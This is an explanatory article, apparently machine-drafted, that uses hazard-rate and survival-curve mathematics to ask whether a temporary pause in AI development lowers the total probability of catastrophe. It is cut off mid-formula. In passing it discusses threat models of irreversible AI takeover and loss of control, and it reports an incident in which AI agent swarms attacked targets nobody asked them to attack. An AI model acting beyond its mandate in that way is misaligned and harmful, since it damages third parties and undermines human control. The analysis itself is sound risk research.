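# How a temporary pause in AI development changes the total probability of catastrophe: hazard-rate and survival-curve models

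## Hazard rates, survival curves and the danger of AI

A temporary pause in AI development is a period during which the most capable AI systems stop becoming more capable, after which development resumes. Its usual purpose is to lower the chance that advanced AI causes an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is unclear whether a pause achieves this, because the dangerous work still lies ahead when the pause ends, and by then the world may be better prepared for it, no better prepared, or worse prepared. Hazard-rate models come from the statistics of lifetimes, and actuaries and engineers use them to describe how long people live and how long machines run. Researchers can use the same models to add up the danger from AI before, during and after a pause and compare it with the total danger without one.

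The question became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable systems) called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a count by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed four options, the first and simplest being a mandatory temporary pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according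 to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), though Karpf himself objected to the industry policing itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". These people disagree about how much to slow down and who should decide, but they all rely on some belief about when the danger comes and how extra time changes it.

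### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that none has happened yet. Take a short interval of length dt. A world that has come through safely so far has a chance λ(t)dt of meeting its catastrophe in that interval. The survival probability S(t), the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t, therefore shrinks by λ(t)S(t)dt, which gives the equation dS/dt = −λ(t)S(t). Since S starts at 1, the solution is

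S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du.

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the area under the hazard curve up to time t. The probability that a catastrophe has happened by then is P(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)).

Hazards from successive periods add up to a cumulative hazard, H, which is larger than the probability of catastrophe. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent (more precisely, 11.3). The probability is below 12 percent because a catastrophe can strike only once, so the hazard in the twelfth month applies only to the roughly 90 percent of cases that reach that month. The difference is small over one year, but over ten years at the same rate the monthly hazards sum to 120 percent, which is possible for a cumulative hazard but not for a probability.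 H = 1.2 means a 69.9 percent chance of catastrophe.

A probability of catastrophe can also be converted into a cumulative hazard. If the probability is 75 percent, the survival probability is 25 percent, so H = ln 4, or 1.386. Gan uses this figure as a scenario for AI development at full speed and assigns half of the hazard to each of two sources. Either source alone would have a hazard of 0.693, which corresponds to a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Because the hazards add, the survival probabilities multiply, and the chance of surviving both sources is 25 percent.

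| Cumulative hazard H | Survival S | Probability of catastrophe P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.12 | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.25 | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.693 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.386 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

At the top of the table H and P are nearly equal, so confusing them matters little when risks are small. Further down, the gap widens. Halving H when P is 75 percent lowers P to 50 percent, a cut of only a third. Removing 0.1 from H always multiplies the survival probability by about 1.105, but this adds 6.4 percentage points when the chance of survival is 60.7 percent and only 2.6 points when it is 25 percent. The same safety measure can therefore have a large or small effect on P, depending on how much other danger there is. This makes it easier to compare policies by their effect on H and convert to P at the end. Gan does the same, and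 quotes the value of a month's delay in units of cumulative hazard instead of percentage points.

### By a date, or ever

The probability of catastrophe by a given date, as in "a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050", depends only on the area under the hazard curve up to that date. The eventual probability of catastrophe, written P without a date, depends on the area under the whole curve. Policies can rank differently on these two measures. For example, moving a dangerous project from 2045 to 2055 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2050, but leaves the eventual probability unchanged if the project is just as dangerous on its new date.

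The probability of eventual catastrophe stays below 100 percent only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build their analysis on this condition in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of technological progress and human survival. To meet it, the hazard has to keep falling, and fast enough. A constant hazard, however small, makes the area infinite. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent within a century and 63.2 percent within a thousand years, and it continues to rise towards 100 percent. Even if the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, the area grows without limit, though very slowly. The area is finite if the hazard falls in proportion to any steeper power of t, such as 1/t².

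"Ever" has an unstated restriction here. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human-caused catastrophes and leave out natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, for which they cite an estimated hazard below one in 870,000 a year. Gan's restriction is tighter, because the 75 percent in the scenario covers only the "takeoff period", which runs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that the danger ends there. If it does, 75 percent is also the eventual probability, but any danger that persists afterwards would make the eventual probability higher.

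### State hazard and step hazard

The shape of the hazard curve depends on where the danger comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to that book but notes a few earlier mentions. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Bostrom's example is a soldier with his head above the parapet, who is more likely to be shot by a sniper the longer he keeps it there. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it disappears once the transition is over. The example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

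The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discusses the same two kinds of risk in *The Precipice* (2020), calling them "state risk" and "transition risk". The second name is now at least as common as Bostrom's. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about the book, gave the rule of thumb that state risks should be dealt with as fast as possible and transition risks managed as sustainably as possible. This is hard to apply to AI, which presents both kinds of risk at once.

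For AI, state hazard is the danger of having systems of a given capability in use. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same dispositions could do catastrophic harm. This danger accumulates for as long as such systems run, whether or not anyone is training a better one. Step hazard is the danger of building the better one. Developers who train a stronger model do not know its properties in advance, and something may go wrong when they find out. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give this example of transition risk, describing an AI with an unknown but immediate impact.

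Gan's model puts the two into one formula. Let F be the capability of the most advanced systems, h(F) the state hazard per month at that capability, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Leaving aside the effect of safety research, which Gan represents by a factor that shrinks both terms as knowledge accumulates, the hazard rate is

λ(t) = h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the integral of the hazard rate over time. The first term becomes the total time spent at each level of capability, weighted by how dangerous that level is. In the second term time cancels out, since (dF/dt)dt is dF, leaving the area under k(F) between the starting capability and the final one. Suppose capability rises from 0 to 1, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month throughout and a total step hazard of 0.2 for the whole climb. If the climb takes 20 months, H = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If it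 takes ten months, the state part halves to 0.1 and the step part stays at 0.2, so H = 0.3.

That cancellation is a disputable assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the pace of development raised to some power. If the power is 1, each advance carries the same danger whether it comes alone or with others. If the power is above 1, several advances at once are more dangerous than the same advances in sequence, so speed adds to the step hazard. If it is below 1, several at once are safer. The AI Futures Project leans towards a power above 1 for the late stages of AI development, when it expects capability to change so quickly that developers would struggle to keep risk assessments up to date. Nobody has measured the power for AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could in advance.

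The balance between the two hazards has probably shifted since Bostrom wrote. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on the book, records his judgement that the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low relative to the step risk from AI. On that view, a decade's delay would add little danger and leave more time to prepare for the step. A freeze in 2014, however, would have held the world at a point where no AI system could do much harm. According to Amodei, even the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks, but those of 2026 can. A freeze today would hold the world at a higher F, so the risks of pausing now include the state hazard at that level.

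### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as a pause

The mathematics above fits only an event that can happen once, because there is no further survival to lose after it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accordingly define a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Ord's examples in the interview with Fitch include a collapse from which civilisation can never recover and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. Gan's definition covers only a catastrophic failure or loss of control caused by misaligned AI, and leaves out wars and deliberate misuse. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months of the September essay, a botnet could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would not count as a catastrophe under any of these definitions, as long as people could recover from it.

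The AI Futures Project counts irreversible AI takeover as the catastrophe, and admits that this is hard to date. One could date it to when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or to when more than a billion people are dead. The late marker is easier to agree on but may fall well after governments have lost the power to intervene. A hazard curve for the early marker will sit further left than one for the late marker, and may enclose more area because some losses of control might prove reversible, so two estimates of P are comparable only if they refer to the same event.

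In a pause, capability stops rising for a length of time D, and then development resumes. A slowdown lowers the pace of development without stopping it, and a permanent ban stops it for good. "Pacing" is a looser term in the 2026 debate. Gan uses it for both slowdowns and pauses, whereas Amodei says it does not mean halting model training. Existing systems stay in use during a pause, so in Gan's model step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Safety research can also continue.

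An actual pause would not stop progress completely. The AI Futures Project suggests that one way to enforce a pause is to require companies to spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers. No company could then train a new frontier model, but engineers could still make existing ones cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data before the pause began and store it for later. Treating F as constant is therefore an idealisation, but it is accurate enough for the arithmetic.

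### A running example

Suppose that development carries a hazard of 0.05 a year for ten years and none afterwards. The hazard curve is a rectangle ten years wide and 0.05 high, so its area, the cumulative hazard H, is 0.5. The survival probability is exp(−0.5), or 60.7 percent, and the eventual probability of catastrophe is P = 39.3 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The example does not specify how the hazard divides between state hazard and step hazard. Setting the hazard to zero after year ten has the same effect as Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the transition does.

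The survival curve starts at 100 percent, falls to 95.1 percent after one year and 77.9 percent after five, and stays at 60.7 percent from the tenth year on. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 22.1 percent within five years and 39.3 percent within either ten or fifty years. The hazard is the same in the first and tenth years, but the chance that the catastrophe happens in the first year is 4.9 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the tenth, because it may already have happened by then.

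If the first four years pass without a catastrophe, a hazard of 0.3 remains, and the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining six years is 25.9 percent. The chance was 39.3 percent at the start, and it has fallen because four of the ten dangerous years have passed, even though no one has made AI safer.

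## How postponement alone changes the total

Each year of development that passes safely leaves less danger ahead, but a pause only postpones the dangerous years that remain. Postponement can still change the total probability of catastrophe, because the wait itself carries some danger and the postponed years may be more or less dangerous than they would have been on their original dates.

### Before, during and after

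Suppose a pause of length D begins at some date. Without the pause, the cumulative hazard over the whole future is B + A, where B is the hazard up to that date and A is the hazard after it. With the pause, the total is B + E + rA. E is the hazard during the pause, mostly the state hazard of the AI systems already in use, and r is a multiplier on the hazard postponed until development resumes. If r = 1, the postponed hazard is the same size but comes later. If r = 0.6, it is 40 percent smaller, and if r = 1.3, it is 30 percent larger.

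The new total is B + E + rA. Subtracting the old total leaves

change in H = E − (1 − r)A.

The first term is the risk that waiting adds, and the second is the later risk that it removes. Because P increases with H, a pause lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe if (1 − r)A is larger than E, leaves it unchanged if the two are equal, and raises it if E is larger. The break-even multiplier is r = 1 − E/A.

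B cancels out, so anyone deciding on a pause can ignore how much danger AI posed in the past, but the size of A matters a great deal. If the pause in the running example began after four years instead of at the start, only 0.3 of the original 0.5 would lie ahead, and the same proportional improvement would reduce the risk by less.

By definition, r is the later hazard with the pause divided by the later hazard without it, so the identity holds whatever makes r rise or fall. People who disagree about pauses disagree about the sizes of E, A and r. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, proves a special case in which a developer stops and then resumes the same path at the same pace through each level of capability. Under that assumption, only safety research during the pause can bring r below 1. If the research achieves nothing, r = 1 and the pause adds its length times the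 state hazard of the system on hold to H, so it cannot lower the total.

### A five-year pause in the running example

The running example has a hazard of 0.05 a year for ten years of development. Suppose developers pause for five years at the start, and the hazard during the pause is 0.002 a year. Then B = 0, A = 0.5 and E = 5 × 0.002 = 0.01. The ten years of development run from year 5 to year 15, with a hazard of 0.05r a year.

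| | Cumulative hazard H | Catastrophe by year 10 | Catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.50 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Pause, r = 0.6 | 0.31 | 14.8% | 26.7% |
| Pause, r = 0.98 | 0.50 | 22.5% | 39.3% |
| Pause, r = 1 | 0.51 | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| Pause, r = 1.3 | 0.66 | 28.5% | 48.3% |

The row for r = 1 shows pure postponement. By year 10 the world has spent five years waiting and five developing, so the cumulative hazard is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 and the probability of catastrophe is 22.9 percent, compared with 39.3 percent without the pause. Five more years of development remain, however, and by year 15 the probability reaches 40.0 percent, slightly higher than without the pause. The pause delayed half of the development hazard until after year 10 and added the small hazard of waiting.

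This is the fixed-date illusion, and it grows stronger the longer the pause lasts. A ten-year pause with r = 1 would cut the ten-year probability to 2.0 percent but raise the eventual probability to 40.5 percent. Even a harmful pause can look good for a long time. With r = 1.3, the paused world has a lower running total than the unpaused one for about twelve and a half years, but its eventual total is almost nine percentage points higher. Many published forecasts only cover the period up to a fixed date. For example, Gan cites a forecast by the group Samotsvety Forecasting that gives a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A long enough pause would lower such a figure regardless of its effect on the total.

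Postponement may still benefit the people who live through it. In the running example, it lowers their chance of catastrophe over five years from 22.1 percent to 1 percent. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a related case in which all progress comes a year early. If progress also eventually ends humanity, the end comes a year early too, and people lose a year of life that nothing replaces. By the same reasoning, a delay would give them an extra year. If humanity instead ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, advancing progress swaps a year at today's quality of life for a year at a higher one, so delay is a loss. These effects on how long and how well people live are legitimate reasons to want or oppose a pause, but they are separate from the eventual probability of catastrophe.

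### Why the later hazard usually decides

In the running example, the break-even multiplier is 0.98. A pause that makes later development 3 percent safer therefore lowers the total, while one that makes it 3 percent more dangerous adds more risk through that change than through the five years of waiting. E covers only the systems that exist when the pause starts, and only for the length of the pause, whereas A covers all the stronger systems built later. If the systems on hold are much less dangerous than their successors, almost any change in r affects the total more than E does.

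Gan's full-speed scenario has similar proportions. It takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project and spreads it over 18 months. At the start, A is the whole cumulative hazard of 1.386. The first system has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so holding it for a year adds 0.028 if safety research achieves nothing. The break-even multiplier is again 0.98. The match with the running example is a coincidence, and both sets of numbers are assumptions. But anyone who thinks that most of the danger comes from systems more capable than the present ones will get a multiplier close to 1.

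The exposure matters more when the pause is long or when it holds a dangerous system in place. The table below gives break-even multipliers for the running example (A = 0.5) across different pause lengths and hazards while waiting. Lower values mean the pause has to achieve more.

| Hazard while waiting, per year | 1-year pause | 5-year pause | 20-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
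| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | none |

If the hazard during a pause is 0.002 a year, a twenty-year pause breaks even by making later development only 8 percent safer. At 0.05 a year, waiting is as dangerous as developing. A five-year pause must then halve the later danger to break even, and a twenty-year pause cannot break even, because its exposure E is 1.0, which is twice A, the total hazard that was ahead. A pause can never reduce the later hazard by more than A, because r cannot fall below zero, but E grows for as long as the pause lasts. At 0.002 a year, E equals A after 250 years, and any longer pause raises the total even if it makes all later development perfectly safe.

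The same thing can happen in months if the system on hold is dangerous enough. In Gan's scenario, capability reaches its halfway point in month 15.1 of 18. Gan's formulas imply a state hazard of about 0.053 a month at that point, more than twenty times the figure at the start. Holding that system for a year, again with no progress on safety, would add 0.64 to the cumulative hazard, with 1.04 still ahead. To break even, the pause would have to remove about 61 percent of the later hazard, compared with 2 percent for a pause at the start. Just before the end of the scenario, a pause would add about 0.6 a month, and there would be almost no later hazard for it to reduce.

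So r determines the answer for a short pause while systems are relatively weak, and E can determine it when the pause is long or the systems are strong. The systems of late 2026 probably still count as weak here, since no known incident has come close to an irreversible loss of control. That judgement could change quickly, and it has to be made again for each proposed start date.

### When danger depends only on technology

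According to an influential argument, delay cannot lower the total at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their simplest model that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which they define very broadly to include both the ability to engineer pathogens and the vaccines and quarantines that protect against them. Some levels are more dangerous than others, and the world passes through each one once as technology advances.

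They write A for the level of technology, but since A already stands for the hazard still ahead, call the level F here and the hazard rate at that level h(F). As with the state part of Gan's formula, the cumulative hazard is the time spent at each level, weighted by the danger there:

H = ∫ h(F) × (dt/dF) dF.

Faster progress makes dt/dF smaller, so each level contributes less hazard to the total. In the extreme case, the world jumps straight from one level to a higher one. This removes a section of the hazard curve, and everything to the right of it shifts left to close the gap.

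A pause inserts a slice into the hazard curve, with width D and height equal to the hazard rate at the level where progress stopped, and moves the rest of the curve to the right without changing its shape. In terms of the identity, r = 1 and E = D × h(F). Since the hazard rate in this model is always above zero, E is positive and the pause raises the total probability of catastrophe, unless the area under the curve is already infinite. In that case, catastrophe is certain either way, and the pause changes only when it happens.

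The result holds even where technology is making the world more dangerous. Suppose the hazard rate is rising and will fall only much later. A burst of progress then raises it at once, because the world reaches the dangerous levels of technology sooner, but the world also leaves those levels sooner. People living at the time could easily conclude from the rise that humanity's prospects had worsened, a mistake Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the "illusion of risky growth". The fixed-date illusion is the reverse mistake, in which a pause keeps the hazard rate low for a few years and people take this for a lasting gain.

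To illustrate the point about standing still, they imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but the world would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialisation and biotechnological hazards again. If it were sent back repeatedly, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

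In one of their simulations, which adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden leap of ten years in technology lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. The cumulative hazard still ahead is about 0.43, so the leap would lose its benefit if it made later hazards just 3 percent higher. The direction of the state-risk result is certain within the model, but the size of the effect depends on the present hazard. Where that hazard is small, a small rise in later hazards can reverse the result.

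In the model, a high peak in the hazard curve is not a reason for a temporary pause. Development resumes afterwards, so the world has to cross the peak either way, and the peak's height doesn't affect the comparison between pausing and continuing. This answers an objection in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an EA Forum post on an earlier version of the work, that the world may still be far to the left of the peak, where the danger is low, and so has little reason to hurry towards it, especially if the peak is very high.

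The objection is much stronger as an argument for stopping permanently, or for a very long time, because a world that never resumes development never reaches the peak. In the running example, a pause at 0.002 a year would take 250 years to accumulate as much hazard as ten years of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a permanent stop at any constant hazard makes an eventual catastrophe certain. But they concede that such a stop can give a civilisation a longer life expectancy than growth does if growth never makes the world safe. At a constant 0.002 a year, the average wait for the catastrophe is 500 years.

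If danger came only from taking new steps, the inserted slice would have a height of zero. E would be 0, r would be 1, and the pause would leave the total unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the economist Charles Jones has a "Russian roulette" model of this kind, in which each risky technology is another pull of the trigger and waiting between pulls doesn't change the odds. Leaving aside any effect of pace, pure postponement raises the total under state hazard and doesn't change it under step hazard. A pause can lower the total only if something improves while capability stands still.

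### When safety follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their result covers only a balanced acceleration, one that moves every determinant of the hazard forward together. A pause in frontier AI is deliberately unbalanced, because it stops one technology while legislatures, courts, security engineers and safety researchers continue their work. Supporters of a pause therefore reject the assumption that makes r exactly 1.

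They give a counterexample to show how much depends on this. With F again for the level of technology, let the hazard rate be

λ(t) = F(t)/(1 + t)².

In this model, more advanced technology always makes the world more dangerous. The denominator stands for policies and tools that make the world safer over time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, safety outpaces it by enough to keep the cumulative hazard at 2, which gives an 86.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If growth speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

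A pause has the opposite effect. Take the slower path, (1 + t)^0.5, and hold technology at its starting level of 1 for a time D. During the pause the hazard rate is 1/(1 + t)², and the exposure adds up to

E = D/(1 + D).

Afterwards, technology follows its old path D later, as (1 + t − D)^0.5, but the denominator has not waited. Integrating from the end of the pause onwards gives a remaining hazard of

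rA = 1/(1 + D) + arctan(√D)/√D.

The sum of the two is

H = 1 + arctan(√D)/√D.

As D shrinks to zero, H approaches 2, the total without a pause. H is 1.785 at D = 1 and 1.605 at D = 3, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 83.2 and 79.9 percent respectively. At D = 1, the exposure during the pause is 0.5, a quarter of the total without a pause. But r falls to 0.64, which reduces the hazard after the pause by 0.71, so the pause still lowers the total. A permanent stop would lower H to 1, or a 63.2 percent chance of catastrophe. In the technology-only model a permanent stop made catastrophe certain, but here the hazard of standing still keeps falling as safety improves.

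Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose this formula to prove a point, and there is no reason to think that AI risk follows it. The part that carries over is that calendar time divides the danger from technology. Adding a calendar-driven danger to the total would not have the same effect. Ord suggests splitting the hazard curve into one part that follows the calendar and another that follows progress. Asteroids and supervolcanoes belong mostly to the first part, nuclear war to the second. If the two parts are added together, a pause leaves the first unchanged and inserts an extra period of risk into the second, so the total still rises. The pause helps only if the passage of time reduces the danger from technology.

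Suppose, in a variant of the running example, that a protective measure such as an international inspection system halves the hazard of AI development once it is in place. Without a pause, the measure arrives halfway through the ten years of development. The cumulative hazard is 0.25 for the first five years and 0.125 for the last five, so H = 0.375 and the probability of catastrophe is 31.3 percent.

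The five-year pause at the start adds an exposure of 0.01. If the inspection system arrives in year 5 because diplomats need five years to negotiate it, all ten years of development after the pause carry half the usual hazard. H falls to 0.26, and the probability of catastrophe is 22.9 percent. If governments instead agree to inspections only after seeing what halfway-advanced AI can do, the system arrives in year 10, halfway through the postponed development. H is then 0.385, and the probability is 32.0 percent. The length of the pause and the effectiveness of the inspections are the same in both cases. The results differ because the system's arrival depends on elapsed time in the first case and on AI capability in the second.

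Some important factors in how dangerous AI is can change during a pause, while others depend on advances in capability. Drafting laws, building inspection capacity and securing data centres all take time, and much of this work can continue while capability stands still. Amodei, in arguing for an extra year or two, assumes the same is true of alignment research. He is partly right, but some lessons may come only from studying stronger systems, and a pause would postpone those lessons along with the danger. Political will may also depend on capability, if voters and governments act only after more capable systems have frightened them.

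Wealth, another determinant of risk, may also depend on technology. In the fuller version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Safety then also depends on the level of technology, which further weakens the case for delay. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. That conclusion is about technology as a whole, whereas a pause confined to frontier AI would leave most other sources of wealth growing.

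Postponement can also increase the risk, because activities that do not depend on frontier capability continue during a pause, including some that its supporters would rather stop. Chip factories may keep producing, and developers outside the agreement may keep working. If either makes the resumed development more dangerous, r rises above 1 and the pause does harm even if the wait itself was safe.

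## Waiting to make a single dangerous launch safer

The value of safety improvements made during a wait is easiest to see when all the danger from AI lies in one event. Suppose developers will eventually switch on a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people in almost every field. A failed launch causes a catastrophe, while after a successful one AI poses no further danger. The probability of failure, q(t), depends on the launch date t and falls as safety researchers make progress.

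Waiting adds a risk here that it did not add in the running example. Catastrophes can come from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which carry a background hazard of b per year. Assume that a successful launch ends this hazard, because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from such threats. Each year of delay then adds b to the cumulative hazard.

### When to stop waiting

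A good outcome requires that no other catastrophe happens before the launch and that the launch works. The chance of both is

W(t) = exp(−bt) × (1 − q(t)).

Differentiating gives

dW/dt = exp(−bt) × [−q′(t) − b(1 − q(t))],

where q′(t) is the rate of change of q, which is negative while safety improves. Waiting a little longer therefore raises W as long as

−q′(t)/(1 − q(t)) > b.

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch. If q is 20 percent now and will be 18 percent in a year, waiting the year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. The wait is worthwhile if the background hazard for that year is below 2.5 percent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits this rule to a minimal model that Binder published in 2021.

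If q falls exponentially at a rate g, then −q′ = gq, and the best moment to launch comes when

q = b/(b + g).

The initial risk does not appear in this formula. A world that starts at 50 percent risk should launch at the same level of risk as one that starts at 20 percent, but it will take longer to reach that level.

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when q has fallen to about 1 percent. If q starts at 20 percent, this takes about 30 years and raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to about 96 percent. The cumulative hazard falls from 0.223 to 0.040, and three quarters of what remains comes from the background hazard during the wait. Launching after ten years already gives a 91.7 percent chance of a good outcome, and the third decade adds less than one percentage point, so ending the pause somewhat early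 lowers the chance only slightly.

The result is sensitive to b. The table keeps safety progress at 10 percent a year and the initial risk at 20 percent.

| Background hazard b, per year | Launch when q reaches | Length of wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80.0% |

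Decision-makers who worry about something narrower than humanity's survival will use a higher b. A government that sees a 1 percent chance a year of its own destruction in a war would launch at 9.1 percent, even if the hazard to humanity as a whole is only 0.1 percent. Giving such a government a better safety technique may do little to reduce the risk. If the technique cuts q from 15 to 9 percent, the government launches immediately at 9 percent, when it would otherwise have launched five years later at 9.1 percent. Others also lose those five years to persuade it to wait longer.

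### Why a constant background hazard forces a launch

Any constant hazard eventually makes a catastrophe certain, so never launching leaves no chance of a good outcome. Launching leaves some chance if q, the probability that the launch causes a catastrophe, is below 1. Launching at some point is therefore better than never launching, even if q is close to 1. If safety work doesn't reduce q, waiting only adds risk, and it is best to launch immediately.

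This also limits how long anyone should wait. After a wait of T years, the chance of a good outcome cannot exceed exp(−bT), even if the launch has become perfectly safe. If b is 0.1 percent a year and the initial risk is 20 percent, waiting more than 223 years is worse than launching at once. If the initial risk is 99 percent, the limit is about 4,600 years.

The conclusion depends on b staying constant, or at least never falling towards zero. Suppose instead that the world gradually gets safer without superintelligence, so that the background hazard over the whole future adds up to 0.1. Never launching then gives a 90.5 percent chance of survival, and a launch with a risk above 9.5 percent would be worse than never launching. The argument for a permanent ban, unlike the argument for a temporary pause, requires something like this to be true.

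The background hazard, b, should include only the risks that a successful launch would end. If a superintelligence could prevent engineered pandemics but not wars between states that each have a superintelligence, the hazard of war would continue both before and after the launch, so it would not affect when to launch.

### How dangerous is the wait?

McAleese quantified both sides of this comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. McAleese took the estimates for the other risks from Ord's *The Precipice*.

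The state risks in that book are much smaller. Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 a century and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, with similar figures for environmental damage. McAleese's total is about 0.003 percent a year, so a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese reckons that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without accumulating much risk.

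New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics this century, and McAleese combines this with Ord's figures for other and unforeseen man-made risks to get about 8 percent. These are mostly step risks, and if superintelligence came late, people would have to face them without its help. Spread evenly over the century, 8 percent is a hazard of a little under 0.09 percent a year, about thirty times the state risks and close to the 0.1 percent used above. This even spread is a simplification, because a step risk arrives when its technology does.

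With these numbers, the rule implies a long wait. Because q falls by one percentage point a year, the chance of a successful launch rises by at least 1 percent of its current value each year, which is well above the background hazard until q reaches zero. Waiting the full 50 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to about 96 percent. But this assumes that q falls linearly. If q instead falls exponentially from the same start and at the same initial pace, or 2 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about 120 years. The launch risk is then 4.3 percent, and the chance of a good outcome is only 86 percent.

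McAleese expects the straight line because more researchers and experiments on systems closer to the real thing would offset diminishing returns. That seems optimistic towards the end, where cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 would have to be as easy as cutting it from 50 to 49. McAleese accepts that diminishing returns would eventually make more delay a mistake, and would not wait hundreds of years.

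Slowing other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can make waiting less risky. McAleese takes this idea, differential technological development, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A pause that also covered the riskiest biotechnology would have a lower b than a pause in AI alone.

In 2022, McAleese could leave existing AI out of the background hazard, b. Today's systems carry a state hazard, which should be included in b if a successful launch would end it. In the running example, this hazard is 0.2 percent a year. Adding it to the 0.1 percent from other causes raises the acceptable launch risk from 1 to 2.9 percent and shortens the wait from 30 years to 19.

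### Counting individual deaths

Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays because he counts the people who would die while waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might be able to cure both. He therefore compares developing AI to a risky operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation.

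Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone's mortality falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are launching now and never launching, a launch with risk q raises life expectancy when (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97.1 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33.3 percent.

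The timing model lets people wait while the launch becomes safer. Let μ₀ be annual mortality before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and μ₁ annual mortality after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent). The life expectancy of someone alive today, if the launch happens at time t, is

L(t) = (1 − exp(−μ₀t))/μ₀ + exp(−μ₀t) × (1 − q(t))/μ₁.

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. If q starts at q₀ and falls exponentially at rate g, the best launch time is

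t* = (1/g) × ln[q₀(μ₀ + g)/(μ₀ − μ₁)],

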